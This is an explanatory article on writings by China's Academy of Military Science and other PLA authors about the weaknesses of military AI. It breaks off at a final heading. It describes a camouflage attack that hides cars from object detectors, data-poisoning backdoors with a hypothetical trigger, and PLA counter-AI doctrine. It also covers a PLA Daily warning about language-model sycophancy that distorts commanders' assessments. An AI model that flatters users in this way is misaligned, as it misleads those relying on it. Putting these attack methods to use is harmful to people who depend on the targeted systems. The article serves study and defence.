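# Chinese Academy of Military Science writings on the weaknesses of military AI

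## What is the Academy of Military Science, and which writings on AI are its own?

The Academy of Military Science (军事科学院, AMS) is the top research institute of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. It opened in Beijing in 1958 and answers directly to the Central Military Commission, which is chaired by Xi Jinping and through which the Communist Party commands the PLA. Its staff help write doctrine, study foreign militaries, and publish both internally and in publicly available newspapers and journals. They now also write about artificial intelligence (AI). Most PLA writing on AI concerns what it could do for the force. A smaller number of authors examine how military AI fails when an enemy feeds it deceptive inputs, when its data are bad, when nobody can see why it gave an answer, or when a commander trusts it too much. Western accounts often credit these warnings to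 "the PLA" or to AMS without much care over who wrote them, although the writers come from many institutions.

For most of its history AMS dealt mainly with strategy, doctrine and military history. In 2017, as part of Xi's overhaul of the armed forces, the commission reorganized the academy and moved technical institutes into it. Bresnick (2024) explains the purpose in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET): the PLA directed AMS to combine emerging technologies with new operational concepts. People who write doctrine for drone swarms, for example, now share an institution with people who work on the swarms' software. The Defense Innovation Institute (国防科技创新研究院), which dates from the same reorganization, is the part of AMS most concerned with AI, with research centres for AI and unmanned systems. AMS's output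 therefore ranges from strategists' newspaper commentary on command to engineers' technical work, such as a camouflage experiment.

### The vocabulary

Nearly all of this writing discusses AI in the context of intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), the PLA's term for war in which AI is central to sensing, deciding and fighting. PLA theorists describe it as the last of three stages, after mechanization, which gave armies engines and armour, and informatization, which gave them networks and precision weapons. Intelligentization is meant to add machine judgement. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligentized warfare as "on the horizon". Bresnick notes that the PLA has still not released official guidance on the concept and keeps the definition vague on purpose.

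Iida Masafumi of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies surveyed the debate in a January 2022 paper, *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*. The paper quotes one working definition from Li Shijiang and colleagues: a "form of warfare that is supported primarily by AI technologies and methods". Li and colleagues belong to the PLA's National Defense University, which is separate from AMS. Some of the writers Iida covers expect a revolution on the scale of gunpowder, while others see an advanced stage of informatized war. Iida attributes the disagreement to different guesses about how fast AI will improve.

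Five terms for failure come up throughout. Brittleness is a system's tendency to work well in familiar conditions but fail sharply when conditions change. For example, a tank detector trained on summer photographs might fail in snow. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. Data poisoning means corrupting training data so that a model learns the wrong thing. Opacity, often called the black-box problem, is the difficulty of seeing why a model gave its answer. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

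The Chinese word 安全 covers both "safety" (the system causes no accidents) and "security" (nobody can break into it), and Bresnick had to choose between them by context. A PLA author quoted in English as calling for "AI safety" may therefore have been writing about hacking. Likewise, 可解释性 can mean "explainability" or "interpretability".

### Two outlets, and who writes in them

Foreign readers encounter these ideas mostly through two publications. One is PLA Daily (解放军报), the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which prints only authorized views. A column there shows what an officer is allowed to say in public, but it is not a statement of policy. Its contributors disagree about how much command authority a machine should have, and Iida found that they had not agreed on a term for decisions that humans and AI make together.

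China Military Science (中国军事科学) is a leading defence journal that foreign specialists commonly treat as AMS's own, but some of its contributors work elsewhere. When Bloomberg reported on the August 2026 issue, the featured authors came from the Army Engineering University and the National University of Defense Technology, the PLA's main technical university. A warning in the journal may therefore reflect the views of an engineer at a teaching institution, and AMS may only have published it.

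The PLA's best-known strategy text causes the same confusion. AMS published the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, but the National Defense University produced the 2020 edition. If a citation omits the year, readers can't tell which institution's edition it refers to. The difference matters particularly for AI because the AMS edition, according to Iida, anticipated informatized war. The debate over intelligentized war intensified several years later.

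Newspaper bylines are less helpful, since many give only a name. On 4 July 2019 the Military Forum page of PLA Daily (2019) carried an essay by Ma Rongsheng on how to study intelligentized war. Ma called military AI a double-edged sword with latent weaknesses and loopholes. Ma argued that intelligentized war depends on powerful algorithms and connected networks, and that the advantage can become a handicap if an enemy attacks them or turns them against their owner, or if they make a fatal error. Ma urged the PLA to develop "counter-AI technology" alongside AI itself. Passages like this can end up in Western reports as the view of PLA strategists, but the byline gives only Ma's name, with no affiliation.

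Ten months later, on 7 May 2020, the same page carried *管控好智能化风险* ("Managing the risks of intelligentization") by Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei (2020). The essay describes an arms race in which no great power dares to fall behind, so each fields systems it knows to be unreliable, and compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. It also warns that algorithms built on big data remain fragile when they meet "toxic" data, and that several AI systems on one battlefield can clash and make each other more fragile still. The newspaper again gave no institution for Xu and Yang, who may work at AMS, at a university or in a combat unit. Both essays are good evidence of what the PLA's newspaper lets its contributors say about AI, but neither counts as AMS writing, because that label requires a stated AMS affiliation.

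### What 59 journal articles contain

Bresnick's account of Chinese doubts about military AI is the fullest in English, and it shows how small AMS's visible share of such writing can be. Bresnick began with a 30 March 2023 snapshot of China National Knowledge Infrastructure, the country's main database of academic journals. The search covered 2020 to 2022 and matched titles or abstracts that paired "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" or "strategic stability". After discarding irrelevant hits, Bresnick read 130 articles in full and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or fielding the technology.

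PLA officers and researchers, including staff of PLA universities, wrote 20 of the 59 articles. Engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Of the other 11, eight gave no affiliation, two came from companies without clear military links and one came from researchers attached to government ministries. About two-thirds of the sample therefore has no confirmed PLA author. But more than three-quarters of the articles appeared in journals that the PLA, the defence industry or other government bodies run, so here too the journal does not reliably indicate an author's affiliation.

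The obstacles fall into seven groups: trust in AI systems, data, network and cyber security, sensors, communications, technical standards, and testing. Most of the authors thought the United States was ahead of China in military AI, while American officials worried that China was ahead. Bresnick sorted the authors' concerns about trust under six headings, with 20 examples in total.

| Heading in Bresnick's table | Examples given | What the authors fear |
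|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 8 | Machine learning hides its reasoning, which lowers trust and adds danger in nuclear command or early warning |
| Predictability | 4 | Systems that act in unforeseen ways raise the risk of accidents and mistakes |
| Reliability | 3 | Unreliable weapons could make war between great powers more likely |
| Controllability | 2 | People may not be able to control AI systems fully |
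| Robustness and security | 2 | Adversarial examples can deceive neural networks trained on specific datasets |
| Bias | 1 | Skewed algorithms, above all in image recognition |

These figures count examples and do not measure how common each worry is. Bresnick's notes also show that many of the examples come from a few articles. Five of the 20 cite the same article by Zeng Zilin, on the US military's adoption of AI and its implications, and the example about adversarial deception cites no other source. Chinese authors may therefore have drawn some of these concerns from American programmes rather than from problems with Chinese systems. Both examples under controllability come from legal articles, one about crimes involving AI weapons and the other about the law of war. These are real Chinese concerns, but attributing them to the PLA would overstate the evidence.

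Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick treated an author's recommendation that China develop some technology as evidence that the author thinks China lacks it. This is a sensible way to read cautious officials, but it will sometimes be wrong. People also recommend more of what is already going well, so the method probably makes the list of Chinese worries look longer.

Bresnick acknowledges other limits. Authors outside the PLA have little access to sensitive programmes, and those inside may not know the latest work or may lack permission to discuss it. Their perceptions may not match reality, and Bresnick does not claim that they influence anyone in command. Authors may censor themselves, and the state may remove whole publications, which would skew the sample in ways outsiders cannot measure. The study period also ends on 31 December 2022, a month after the release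 of ChatGPT, which is too early to include PLA writing on the large language models that now dominate the field.

AMS is not among the seven most common author affiliations in the 59 articles. The National University of Defense Technology is the most common with 14, followed by the Northwest Institute of Mechanical and Electrical Engineering with six and a data-link laboratory of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group with five. Four institutions, including the Dalian Naval Academy, have four each. China Military Science is also not among the seven most common journals. National Defense Technology published the most articles, with nine.

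AMS's absence from the lists may not mean much. The lists stop at four affiliations and two articles, so AMS could have a few authors in the sample and still not appear. The search terms matter more because they favour weapons and nuclear stability. An AMS article on command decisions or data quality could easily have neither "weapon" nor "deterrence" in its abstract.

### Articles that AMS authors signed

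In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a study for the American research organization CNA, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) examined 52 press articles on intelligentized war and found that AMS authors had written more than a quarter of them (at least 14). On this evidence, AMS contributes heavily to the public discussion of the subject, and its strategists reach the public more through newspapers than through the journals that Bresnick searched. But only two articles that bear on AI's weaknesses or the limits of its authority can be matched to named AMS authors, a date and an outlet.

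Lei Shuai and Lu Bin, both of whom Pollpeter and Kerrigan place at AMS, wrote the first column, published in PLA Daily on 1 November 2019. It is about the credibility of data, and it is the only confirmed AMS column that deals directly with a way military AI goes wrong.

The second appeared in PLA Daily on 18 April 2019 and asked how much command authority AI should have. Iida attributes the article to AMS and names its authors as Yuan Yun, Gao Dongming and Zhang Yujun. They would give AI command of fast tactical tasks such as air and missile defence, hand over part of campaign planning, and keep strategic decisions with people. At the tactical level they worry more about human slowness than about machine failure, though they make exceptions for politically sensitive operations and complex environments.

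"Yuan Yun" is probably Yuan Yi (袁艺), whose name often comes up in connection with AMS and AI, though the identification is unconfirmed. The character 艺 is read *yi* in Mandarin, but Japanese writes the same word as 芸, which Mandarin speakers read as *yun*. Iida's paper first came out in Japanese, so the name could easily have changed on its way into English. The English version has at least one other slip of this kind, where the Chinese characters for intelligentized warfare stand beside the English for informatized warfare.

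Two more PLA Daily articles from 2019 share authors with the April piece. Yuan wrote with Guo Yonghong and Bai Guangwei on 12 September about combining mechanization, informatization and intelligentization, and Gao wrote with Zhou Xiaocheng on 6 December about human-machine teamwork. Iida gives no institution for either article. Both are probably at least partly AMS work, but this is uncertain because people move between PLA institutions and write with colleagues elsewhere.

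Other people are also cited as AMS voices on AI, but it is harder to tell whether their writings are the academy's own. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite Chen Dongheng (陈东恒), He Lei (何雷) and Yuan Yi without giving an affiliation. He Lei is a former vice president of AMS, and Yao Yunzhu (姚云竹), a retired major general, spent much of her career there, but that does not make everything they publish the academy's work. None of the four is confirmed to have signed an article on AI risk as an AMS author, unless Yuan Yi is Iida's "Yuan Yun".

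A handful of Chinese-language web searches for the academy's name with "artificial intelligence" and "risk" found no signed AMS text. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because much PLA research never reaches the open web. It is also unknown whether China Military Science has ever published an article by an AMS author on the vulnerabilities of AI.

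## How can deceptive inputs and bad data make military AI fail?

The clearest AMS work on AI failure comes from its engineers. In 2021, eight researchers, seven of them at the academy's Defense Innovation Institute, published a paint pattern that hides a car from object-detection software.

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes. Each box has a position, a confidence that it contains some object, and a probability for each type of object, such as "car" or "person". These numbers come from a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose settings developers have tuned on many labelled pictures. The tuning picks up whatever statistical patterns separated cars from everything else in those pictures, which need not match the features a person would use.

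An adversarial example is an input altered to make a neural network give a wrong answer. Because an image-recognition network works by arithmetic, anyone with a copy can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the score for "car", change the pixels to lower that score, and repeat. Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google reported in 2013 that changes too faint for people to notice could produce a wrong answer.

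On a battlefield, an attacker usually can't access the enemy's image files and has to change the object itself. This is harder than editing a file because the deceptive pattern must still work after printing, in shifting light, at different distances and from every viewing angle. Earlier researchers often used flat stickers or posters, which stop working when the camera moves to the other side of the object.

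### The camouflage experiment

In *FCA* (Full-coverage Camouflage Attack), Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) wrapped a pattern around a three-dimensional model of a car, covering everything except the glass, tyres and lights. They placed the model in scenes from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Using 12,500 training images, they adjusted the pattern to lower three outputs of the YOLO-V3 detector: the overlap between its box and the real car, its confidence that an object was there, and its probability for "car". They also kept neighbouring pixels similar so that the pattern would look less odd to people, which weakened the attack slightly.

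An attacker will rarely have a copy of the enemy's detector, so a pattern tuned against one detector is useful mainly if it also fools others. Wang and colleagues tested theirs on four detectors not used in the tuning, with 3,000 images from many angles and distances. They counted a detection as correct if the overlap between the predicted box and the true one was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. They then printed the pattern on an office laser printer, stuck it to a toy car and took 144 photographs with a phone, from eight directions and three distances in three surroundings.

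| Detector | Simulator, plain car | Simulator, camouflaged | Toy, plain | Toy, camouflaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-V5 | 92.07% | 32.07% | 100% | 65.28% |
| Faster R-CNN | 86.04% | 34.00% | 88.89% | 24.31% |
| SSD | 81.54% | 28.67% | 78.47% | 29.17% |
| Mask R-CNN | 89.24% | 30.80% | 96.53% | 29.17% |

(The running text of the paper swaps the toy-car figures for SSD and Faster R-CNN. The figures here follow its table.)

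In the simulator, the camouflage cut correct detection by 52 to 60 percentage points on every detector. Covering the whole vehicle explains only part of this drop. With a rival pattern on the roof, bonnet and doors, YOLO-V5's correct detection rate was 72.58%, and it fell to 60.52% when that pattern was extended over the whole body. The remaining 28 points came from how Wang and colleagues had tuned their own pattern.

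The pattern affected YOLO-V5 the most in the simulator but the least on the toy car, which YOLO-V5 still found in 94 of the 144 photographs. Faster R-CNN was affected least in the simulator but found the toy in only 35 photographs. The rival partial pattern had no effect on YOLO-V5 when placed on a physical object. An attacker who designs a pattern in simulation therefore can't be sure which real systems it will fool.

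In another simulated test against YOLO-V5, the camouflage nearly always worked at close range and at the farthest setting, but failed in up to 31% of cases at middle distances. It probably worked at the farthest setting because a distant car gives the detector few pixels. When an obstacle hid a small part of the car, the camouflage's success rate at middle distances fell to about 62%.

A side result from Wang and colleagues suggests a defence they did not test. For each of the four detectors, they collected the training images in which the camouflage had failed to hide the car. Each set held between 17% and 29% of the images, but almost no image appeared in all four sets, and together they covered 41.1%. A defender running all four detectors would therefore have caught the car in more images than with any one alone, though false alarms would presumably rise as well.

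The experiment's conditions were very different from those a military sensor would face. All four detectors were trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with 80 types of object, and were tested on ordinary colour images. A military detector would be trained on its own imagery, much of it thermal or radar, where the colour of paint matters little. It could also follow a vehicle over many frames and compare several sensors, whereas this test scored single pictures. The test also left out mud, dust and worn paint. The detectors date from between 2015 and 2021 and had no special protection, so the percentages should not be read as failure rates for systems built in 2026. Wang and colleagues said they chose a car because traffic surveillance is common in daily life.

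The paper shows that by 2021 people at AMS knew from their own experiments how a detector can fail, and could build an attack that outperformed the published alternatives. The first author, Donghua Wang, was at Zhejiang University. Three of the seven AMS authors gave email addresses at the National University of Defense Technology, so even a paper with a clear affiliation can have ties to two PLA institutions.

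### What a missed target could cost

In a 2022 workshop paper, *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field*, Yuwei Chen tried to connect detection errors, such as missing a car in a photograph, to defeat in battle. Such an error does not by itself mean a battle is lost. The paper's title and subject make it easy to mistake for AMS work, but Chen, its only author, was at the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment, a research institute of the state aircraft industry.

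Chen starts from the kill chain, the six steps of an attack: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Militaries want AI because it could shorten most of these steps and therefore the total time. Chen argues that adversarial examples would lengthen four of them: finding, fixing, targeting and assessing. Tracking uses little AI, but a deceptive image that enters the system during tracking can pass to later steps with the updated target information and disrupt them.

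Chen measured this effect in the commercial wargame *Command: Modern Operations*. A blue force with F-35 fighters and an RQ-180 reconnaissance drone attacked an airfield that a red force defended with F-22s and air defences. In the first run, the drone found the target in one second, and blue completed the strike in six minutes without losing an aircraft. In the second run, the airfield carried an adversarial pattern. Detection took 358 seconds, and fixing the location took 705. The drone had to approach to within about three nautical miles, where red's air defences shot it down. Blue lost four aircraft and abandoned the mission after about 31 minutes.

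Chen, however, assumed the pattern's effect on the drone's sensors, setting a detectability coefficient to 1 for the plain airfield and to a random value between 0.1 and 0.9 for the disguised one. The wargame therefore shows how much a strike might suffer if recognition failed, but gives no evidence that a pattern would cause that failure. Wang and colleagues' camouflage reduced detection of the toy car to between 27% and 65% of its original level, which falls within Chen's range, but a phone photograph of a toy is a poor guide to a drone's view of an airfield.

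Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang give another reason for caution in a PLA Daily column on combat simulation, printed in May 2020 beside Xu and Yang's essay on managing AI risks. They argue that war is so random that one simulation run, or even the average of many, may land far from the real outcome, so officers should use simulations to explore a problem and not to predict results. Chen's two engagements are likewise useful for exploring the problem, not for predicting results. Chen also notes that developers can make a model more robust by adding adversarial examples to its training, so the disguised airfield might not stay hidden for long.

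### Bad data, with and without an enemy

Adversarial examples target a model after training, while data poisoning corrupts the data used to train it. Suppose a coastguard trains a model to tell patrol boats from fishing boats using 1,000 labelled photographs. Someone slips in 30 pictures of patrol boats with an orange float on the bow, all labelled "fishing boat". The model learns that an orange float means a fishing boat. It passes every test because the test photographs contain no such floats, but it mistakes a real patrol boat carrying one for a fishing boat. Researchers call this kind of hidden trigger a backdoor. Cruder poisoning adds enough wrong labels to make the model worse at everything, which is easier to notice.

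PLA writers worry at least as much about bad data that no one has tampered with as about tampered training sets. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025), by a Japanese army officer, is the best survey of their views. It covers all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily printed in 2023, 132 of which dealt with intelligentization or the military use of AI.

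The contributors Takagi cites note that machine learning usually needs examples labeled with the right answer, but reconnaissance images and intercepted signals arrive unlabeled. The enemy also uses camouflage and deception, so true and false data are mixed and hard to tell apart. Combat produces large amounts of anomalous data, and operations across land, sea, air and networks can distort or corrupt records as they pass between systems. A model trained on such data finds correlations whether or not they are meaningful. Some contributors conclude that methods that worked for speech recognition or self-driving cars, where clean data are plentiful, will run into limits in war.

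They applied the same reasoning to large language models. Some wrote that ChatGPT could give only random answers on military subjects that its training data did not cover, could not update itself in real time, and was vulnerable to an adversary who contaminated the data. This description fits the chatbots of 2023 and is now out of date. The complaint about labels has held up better because it concerns the data a battlefield supplies, which a more capable model doesn't change much.

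More recent articles describe the PLA's own problems with data. *PLA Watch #5* (Morris, Gao and Wei 2025), a newsletter of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, summarizes PLA Daily articles from May 2025 on data in command. One, about a missile brigade's attempt to link reconnaissance, command and strike units, lists incompatible hardware and software, data stored in separate systems, and commanders who don't know how to use the data. These complaints are about Chinese equipment and officers, so they are better evidence of what goes wrong in the PLA than the worries in Bresnick's sample that trace back to an article on the American military.

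### Do PLA theorists overlook these weaknesses?

Takagi concluded that the PLA is "deeply aware" of the dangers and limits of AI and autonomous systems. Takagi was writing partly in response to American experts who had suggested that Chinese theorists overlook these systems' vulnerabilities and overestimate what they can do. The newspaper's contributors discuss loss of control over weapons, malfunctions caused by biased training data, accidental first strikes, escalation too fast for political leaders to keep up with, and violations of the laws of war. Takagi found similar points in American articles on the subject.

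Takagi argues more convincingly than the American experts about whether the weaknesses go unnoticed, because the warnings in PLA Daily are too varied to dismiss as a formality. But the same survey supports the American experts to some extent on whether the weaknesses are given the right weight. Takagi counted the articles on particular uses of AI (40 on decision-making, 27 on unmanned weapons, 14 on influencing people's thinking and 10 on awareness of the battlefield) but quantified the warnings only as "many" or "some", so readers cannot tell whether a tenth of the 132 articles discuss failure or half of them do.

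Some of the optimism is also weakly supported. Takagi describes a forecast in which AI first advises commanders, then drafts whole operational plans, and finally dominates decisions in battle. One argument for the last stage is that AI had outscored most people on the American bar exam and a biology olympiad. But exams have clear questions and reliable facts, which other contributors to the same newspaper expect a battlefield to lack.

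Enthusiasts for military AI argue that although today's AI may be limited, new abilities could emerge with enough data and a large enough model, and a new form of war could make the old problems irrelevant. They compare this with London in the early twentieth century, where manure from 300,000 horses seemed impossible to deal with until cars replaced horses. The comparison works badly for deception because, unlike a fixed problem, an enemy will adapt its tricks to whatever replaces the current technology.

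Takagi thinks the PLA's gamble on AI could succeed or fail, and gives a historical example of each outcome. In the 1920s the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet expected bombing to win wars by itself, but the Second World War proved him wrong. Germany developed its theory of fast armoured warfare while tanks were still primitive, and used it to defeat France in 1940. Takagi thinks the PLA knows that it may be overestimating AI and is going ahead anyway.

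It is hard to say how freely the newspaper's contributors could argue otherwise. RAND (2026) describes intelligentization as a top priority of Xi Jinping, so a writer in PLA Daily has good reason to pair each warning with a promise. Takagi's survey also treats the contributors as speaking for the PLA as a whole and does not sort them by institution, so it can't show how many of the warnings come from AMS. Some of the contributors may well work there, given how often AMS staff appear in the newspaper.

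### The same weaknesses as targets

If bad data and deceptive inputs can defeat the PLA's AI, they can defeat an enemy's too. Xu and Yang came close to this point in 2020 when they wrote that reliability depends on more than good design, because in war each side routinely breaks into and damages the other's systems. By 2025, PLA writers were treating such attacks on an enemy's AI as a distinct type of operation, which English accounts call counter-AI warfare.

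The fullest English description is Singer and Graham's (2025) Defense One article, *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, which draws mainly on the PLA's newspapers and journals. They report that a PLA Daily article in May 2025 divided the enemy's AI into three targets: data, algorithms and computing power. Attacks on data give the AI false or corrupted information and change how vehicles look to its sensors. Attacks on algorithms use crafted inputs to exploit a model's weak spots. Attacks on computing power damage data centres and communication links, or overload them with noise. The article recommended attacking all three at once. The camouflage that Wang and colleagues designed would fall under the first two, since it changes a vehicle's appearance to exploit flaws in particular algorithms.

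The original is almost certainly an article by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie, whose title translates as "Focusing on Counter-AI Operations in Intelligentized Warfare". Morris and colleagues cite it from PLA Daily of 20 May 2025, and the newspaper, month and subject all match. Morris and colleagues read the article as a response to the expectation that the United States will rely heavily on AI in a future war. Neither English account gives an institution for Kang or Li, so there is no evidence that the article came from AMS.

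It is less clear how far the PLA has put this idea into practice. Defense One describes an exercise at the Zhurihe training ground in which a red commander set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The attacking blue force, which had AI-assisted targeting, fired at the decoys and gave away its own positions, and the exercise controllers ruled that it had lost more than half of its fire units. The exercise is good evidence that PLA units practise against opponents who use AI, but weaker evidence that they practise attacking the AI itself, because a convincing dummy gun would also fool a human observer. The same caveat applies to an air force drone regiment that added "real and fake targets" to its drills in August 2023.

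The same account mentions a 2024 study by unnamed PLA researchers that is closer to the technical literature. The study lists data pollution, backdoors and adversarial attacks among the ways to disable an opponent's systems. Chinese companies also sell related products. Huaqin Technology advertises camouflage that works against radar and infrared sensors as well as cameras. Printed paper on a toy car could not do that, but the advertisement doesn't prove that the camouflage works. RealAI sells software that automatically generates inputs meant to fool a customer's own models. RealAI markets it for defense, but the inputs it finds could be just as useful to someone attacking a similar model.

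## Why do PLA writers worry about opaque systems and commanders who trust them too much?

A decoy or a poisoned dataset does harm when a person believes the machine's output and gives an order based on it. PLA Daily contributors regularly describe the commander as the last check on a machine's mistakes, but some doubt that commanders will notice those mistakes in time. Their doubts concern opacity, unpredictability and automation bias, which often occur together but have different causes.

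Suppose a brigade's targeting software marks a warehouse as an enemy command post, with 93% confidence. The duty officer can't see that the score is based mostly on the number of lorries parked outside. This opacity is a problem even if the software is right, because the officer can't check.

The software is also unpredictable, because it has only been used in dry country. The river has now flooded, lorries of every kind have moved to the high ground around the warehouse, and nobody knows how the software behaves in a flood. Telling the officer the rule ("many lorries mean a command post") would not solve this, since a rule that is easy to understand can still fail in new conditions.

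Meanwhile, a drone picture on the next screen shows people carrying stretchers into the building. The officer sees it but, with two minutes left, assumes the software has better information and approves the strike, an error known as automation bias. Better explanations would make the software less opaque, and tests in flooded areas would make it more predictable, but an officer who ignores contrary evidence could still make the same mistake.

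### How a commander ends up approving bad advice

The argument begins with the commander's need to tell good advice from bad. A commander can ask a staff officer why the eastern bridge is the better crossing, and notice that the answer depends on last week's water level. The reasons behind a neural network's recommendation are spread across millions of numbers. A chatbot can explain its answer in words, but the explanation may not match the calculations that produced it.

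Opacity would matter less if the system had a reliable record. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they work. But a military model is tested mostly in exercises, and a real enemy will try to create conditions that the exercises left out. In a 2020 PLA Daily essay on AI risks, Xu and Yang wrote that immature technology makes robustness and predictability hard to guarantee. In a PLA Daily article of 5 November 2026, the author extends the point to command, arguing that AI makes the battlefield look more transparent but leaves uncertainty in every link of the chain of command, where it is harder to see.

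Time pressure then pushes the commander to accept the advice anyway. A contributor to PLA Daily (2021) illustrated this with the OODA loop, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The contributor wrote that it took about three days in the 1991 Gulf War, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. In the 2020 fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, drones found and struck targets almost at once. The contributor concluded that decisions based on a commander's experience alone had become "dull and slow".

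The figures probably exaggerate the trend because they measure different tasks. Three days is roughly how long planners needed in 1991 to prepare one day's air operations, while ten minutes is closer to the time needed to hit a single target that has just appeared. Still, armies want AI largely because it saves time, and a commander who spends that time checking its advice loses much of the benefit.

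Xu and Yang imagined an extreme case, a fully automated battlefield on which AI picks out targets, from missile silos to aircraft carriers, as soon as war begins. The opponent would have less time to respond, so each side would be more tempted to strike first. They thought human oversight of both tactical and strategic decisions might weaken greatly or disappear.

### What PLA Daily has printed since the end of 2024

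On New Year's Eve 2024 the newspaper carried an article on AI and command that foreign outlets reported widely. According to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025), the article's author argued that AI cannot replace human decision-makers because it lacks self-awareness. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* reports that the author preferred a model in which humans plan and AI executes. Machines would analyse data and suggest actions, and commanders would make the final decision, partly to guard against errors caused by AI's "black-box nature". The author added that AI cannot reflect on its actions or take responsibility for them.

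These reasons differ in strength. Self-awareness has little to do with whether software can tell a hospital from a command post. Responsibility is a serious legal and moral matter, but knowing whom to blame does not improve the decision. The black-box argument is about failure, but leaving the final decision to a human helps only if that person can recognize a bad suggestion, which is difficult when the system is opaque.

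The New Year's Eve article also conflicts with the 2019 column in which three AMS authors would let AI command air and missile defence. According to The Week, its author cited autonomous missile defence as a case where human operators typically keep the final decision. PLA Daily has therefore printed opposite views on missile defence, the task where time is shortest, and the more permissive view came from AMS.

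In April 2025 the newspaper warned, according to Defense One, that commanders can become dependent on technology and amplify biases in a model's training data. It proposed that instructors add deception to simulations and run war games with people and machines together, so that officers learn to spot bad advice and overrule it. Later commentary proposed war games in which instructors could see when an officer overrode a wrong algorithm and have the officer explain why.

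Such drills are a better answer to automation bias than a rule that humans must make the decisions, because they let officers experience a machine being wrong. But the drills would also need cases where the machine is right but looks wrong. Officers who saw only faulty advice might learn to reject all advice from machines, and the PLA would lose the speed it wanted.

The article of 9 June 2026 was about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is true. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the article attributed this tendency to how developers train models and to feedback from users. Developers tune language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. People tend to rate answers higher when they agree with them, so the tuning rewards models for agreeing with users, sometimes even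 when the user is obviously wrong.

The author warned that a sycophantic model could reinforce a user's prejudices and create "information cocoons". It could also distort assessments and leave out alternatives to support a choice the commander had already made. As the PLA brings generative AI into command, intelligence assessment and wargaming, the author expected more tactical and strategic miscalculation, more losses and more collateral damage. The Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025) had described the same danger ten months earlier.

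Sycophancy also weakens the remedy from April 2025. Officers in those drills learn to act when the machine's advice conflicts with other evidence or with their own judgement. But if a commander who already expects a landing in the north asks a sycophantic model to assess the threat, the model will stress the evidence for a northern landing. The commander will feel confirmed and see no conflict that might prompt them to reconsider. A drill for this problem would have to teach officers to ask the same question from opposite assumptions and compare the answers.

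Two later columns deal with overconfidence more generally. In one, published on 21 June 2026, Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao discussed "precise command", the ideal of directing forces with detailed, exact information. They warned that commanders who treat precision as absolute may misjudge situations and use rigid tactics, because a flood of information can create new kinds of uncertainty. They wanted commanders to practise making decisions with incomplete information.

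Sun Ailong and Li Chaofan give the most direct account of automation bias, in a column of 8 December 2026. They describe commanders who gradually come to depend on software that quickly produces a "near-perfect" plan, until some let it make the final decision on matters of life and death. They call this 唯算是从, roughly "obeying only the algorithm". They want the human to act as the last "gate" and to take back authority at once if the system's instructions conflict with the design of the operation.

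Their rule would catch an instruction to attack in the wrong sector but not the strike on the warehouse, because destroying a command post fits the plan and the mistake is about what the building is. For false information, Sun and Li recommend checking sources against one another, which would help the duty officer if there were time. They also warn that a unit at the far end of the chain, acting on its own without enough constraints, may pursue destruction to the point of breaking the rules of engagement.

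### Pressure in the other direction

In the same weeks, PLA Daily printed columns that recommended some of what these writers fear. On 24 November 2026, Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng welcomed the prospect of algorithms giving commanders a ranked intelligence product instead of large amounts of raw data. The algorithms would judge the reliability of each item and screen out the clutter. They wrote that understanding of the battlefield would expand from what people can comprehend to what machines can compute, including connections that people would struggle to notice.

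Zhang and Meng have a point about volume, since no staff can read everything that modern sensors collect. But such a filter might discard the drone picture of the stretchers as clutter. The officer would then never see the contrary evidence, so training against automation bias would not help. Zhang and Meng treat the loss of raw data as progress and propose no way for a commander to check what the filter removed.

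A day later, Zhang Xicheng called preparation for intelligentized war a compulsory question and wrote that failing to answer it was the greatest risk. Zhang complained that some units have received new equipment but still plan and command by old experience and habit. A PLA Daily article of 24 October 2026 opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that new military technology changes how armies fight, often against their commanders' will.

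If officers are ignoring their new systems, as Zhang Xicheng complains, the PLA may currently suffer more from too little trust than from too much. Neither Zhang Xicheng nor Sun and Li name a unit or an incident, so the relative size of the two problems is unknown. An officer could easily be told both to use a system more and to trust it less, without guidance on which advice applies in a given case.

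### Whose warnings are they?

None of the warnings about opacity, dependence or sycophancy since the end of 2024 has a confirmed AMS author. The English accounts of the articles from December 2024, April 2025 and June 2026 do not give the writers' institutions. Sun and Li, and Zhu and Cai, signed their columns without an affiliation. A translator's note to Rong and Hu's (2025) *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* does give an affiliation, placing Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng at the National Defense University's College of Joint Operations.

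The closest link to AMS is He Lei, the academy's former vice president. Defense One reports that in 2024 He Lei urged tight limits on wartime AI and insisted that humans keep authority over life and death. It identifies He Lei only as a lieutenant general, without an AMS post, so the statement does not count as AMS writing.

The government says much the same in public. On 11 March 2026 the defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, criticized letting algorithms decide who lives and who dies. He was answering a question about American use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran, so the remark is weak evidence of the limits the PLA sets for itself.

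### Does keeping a human in charge solve the problem?

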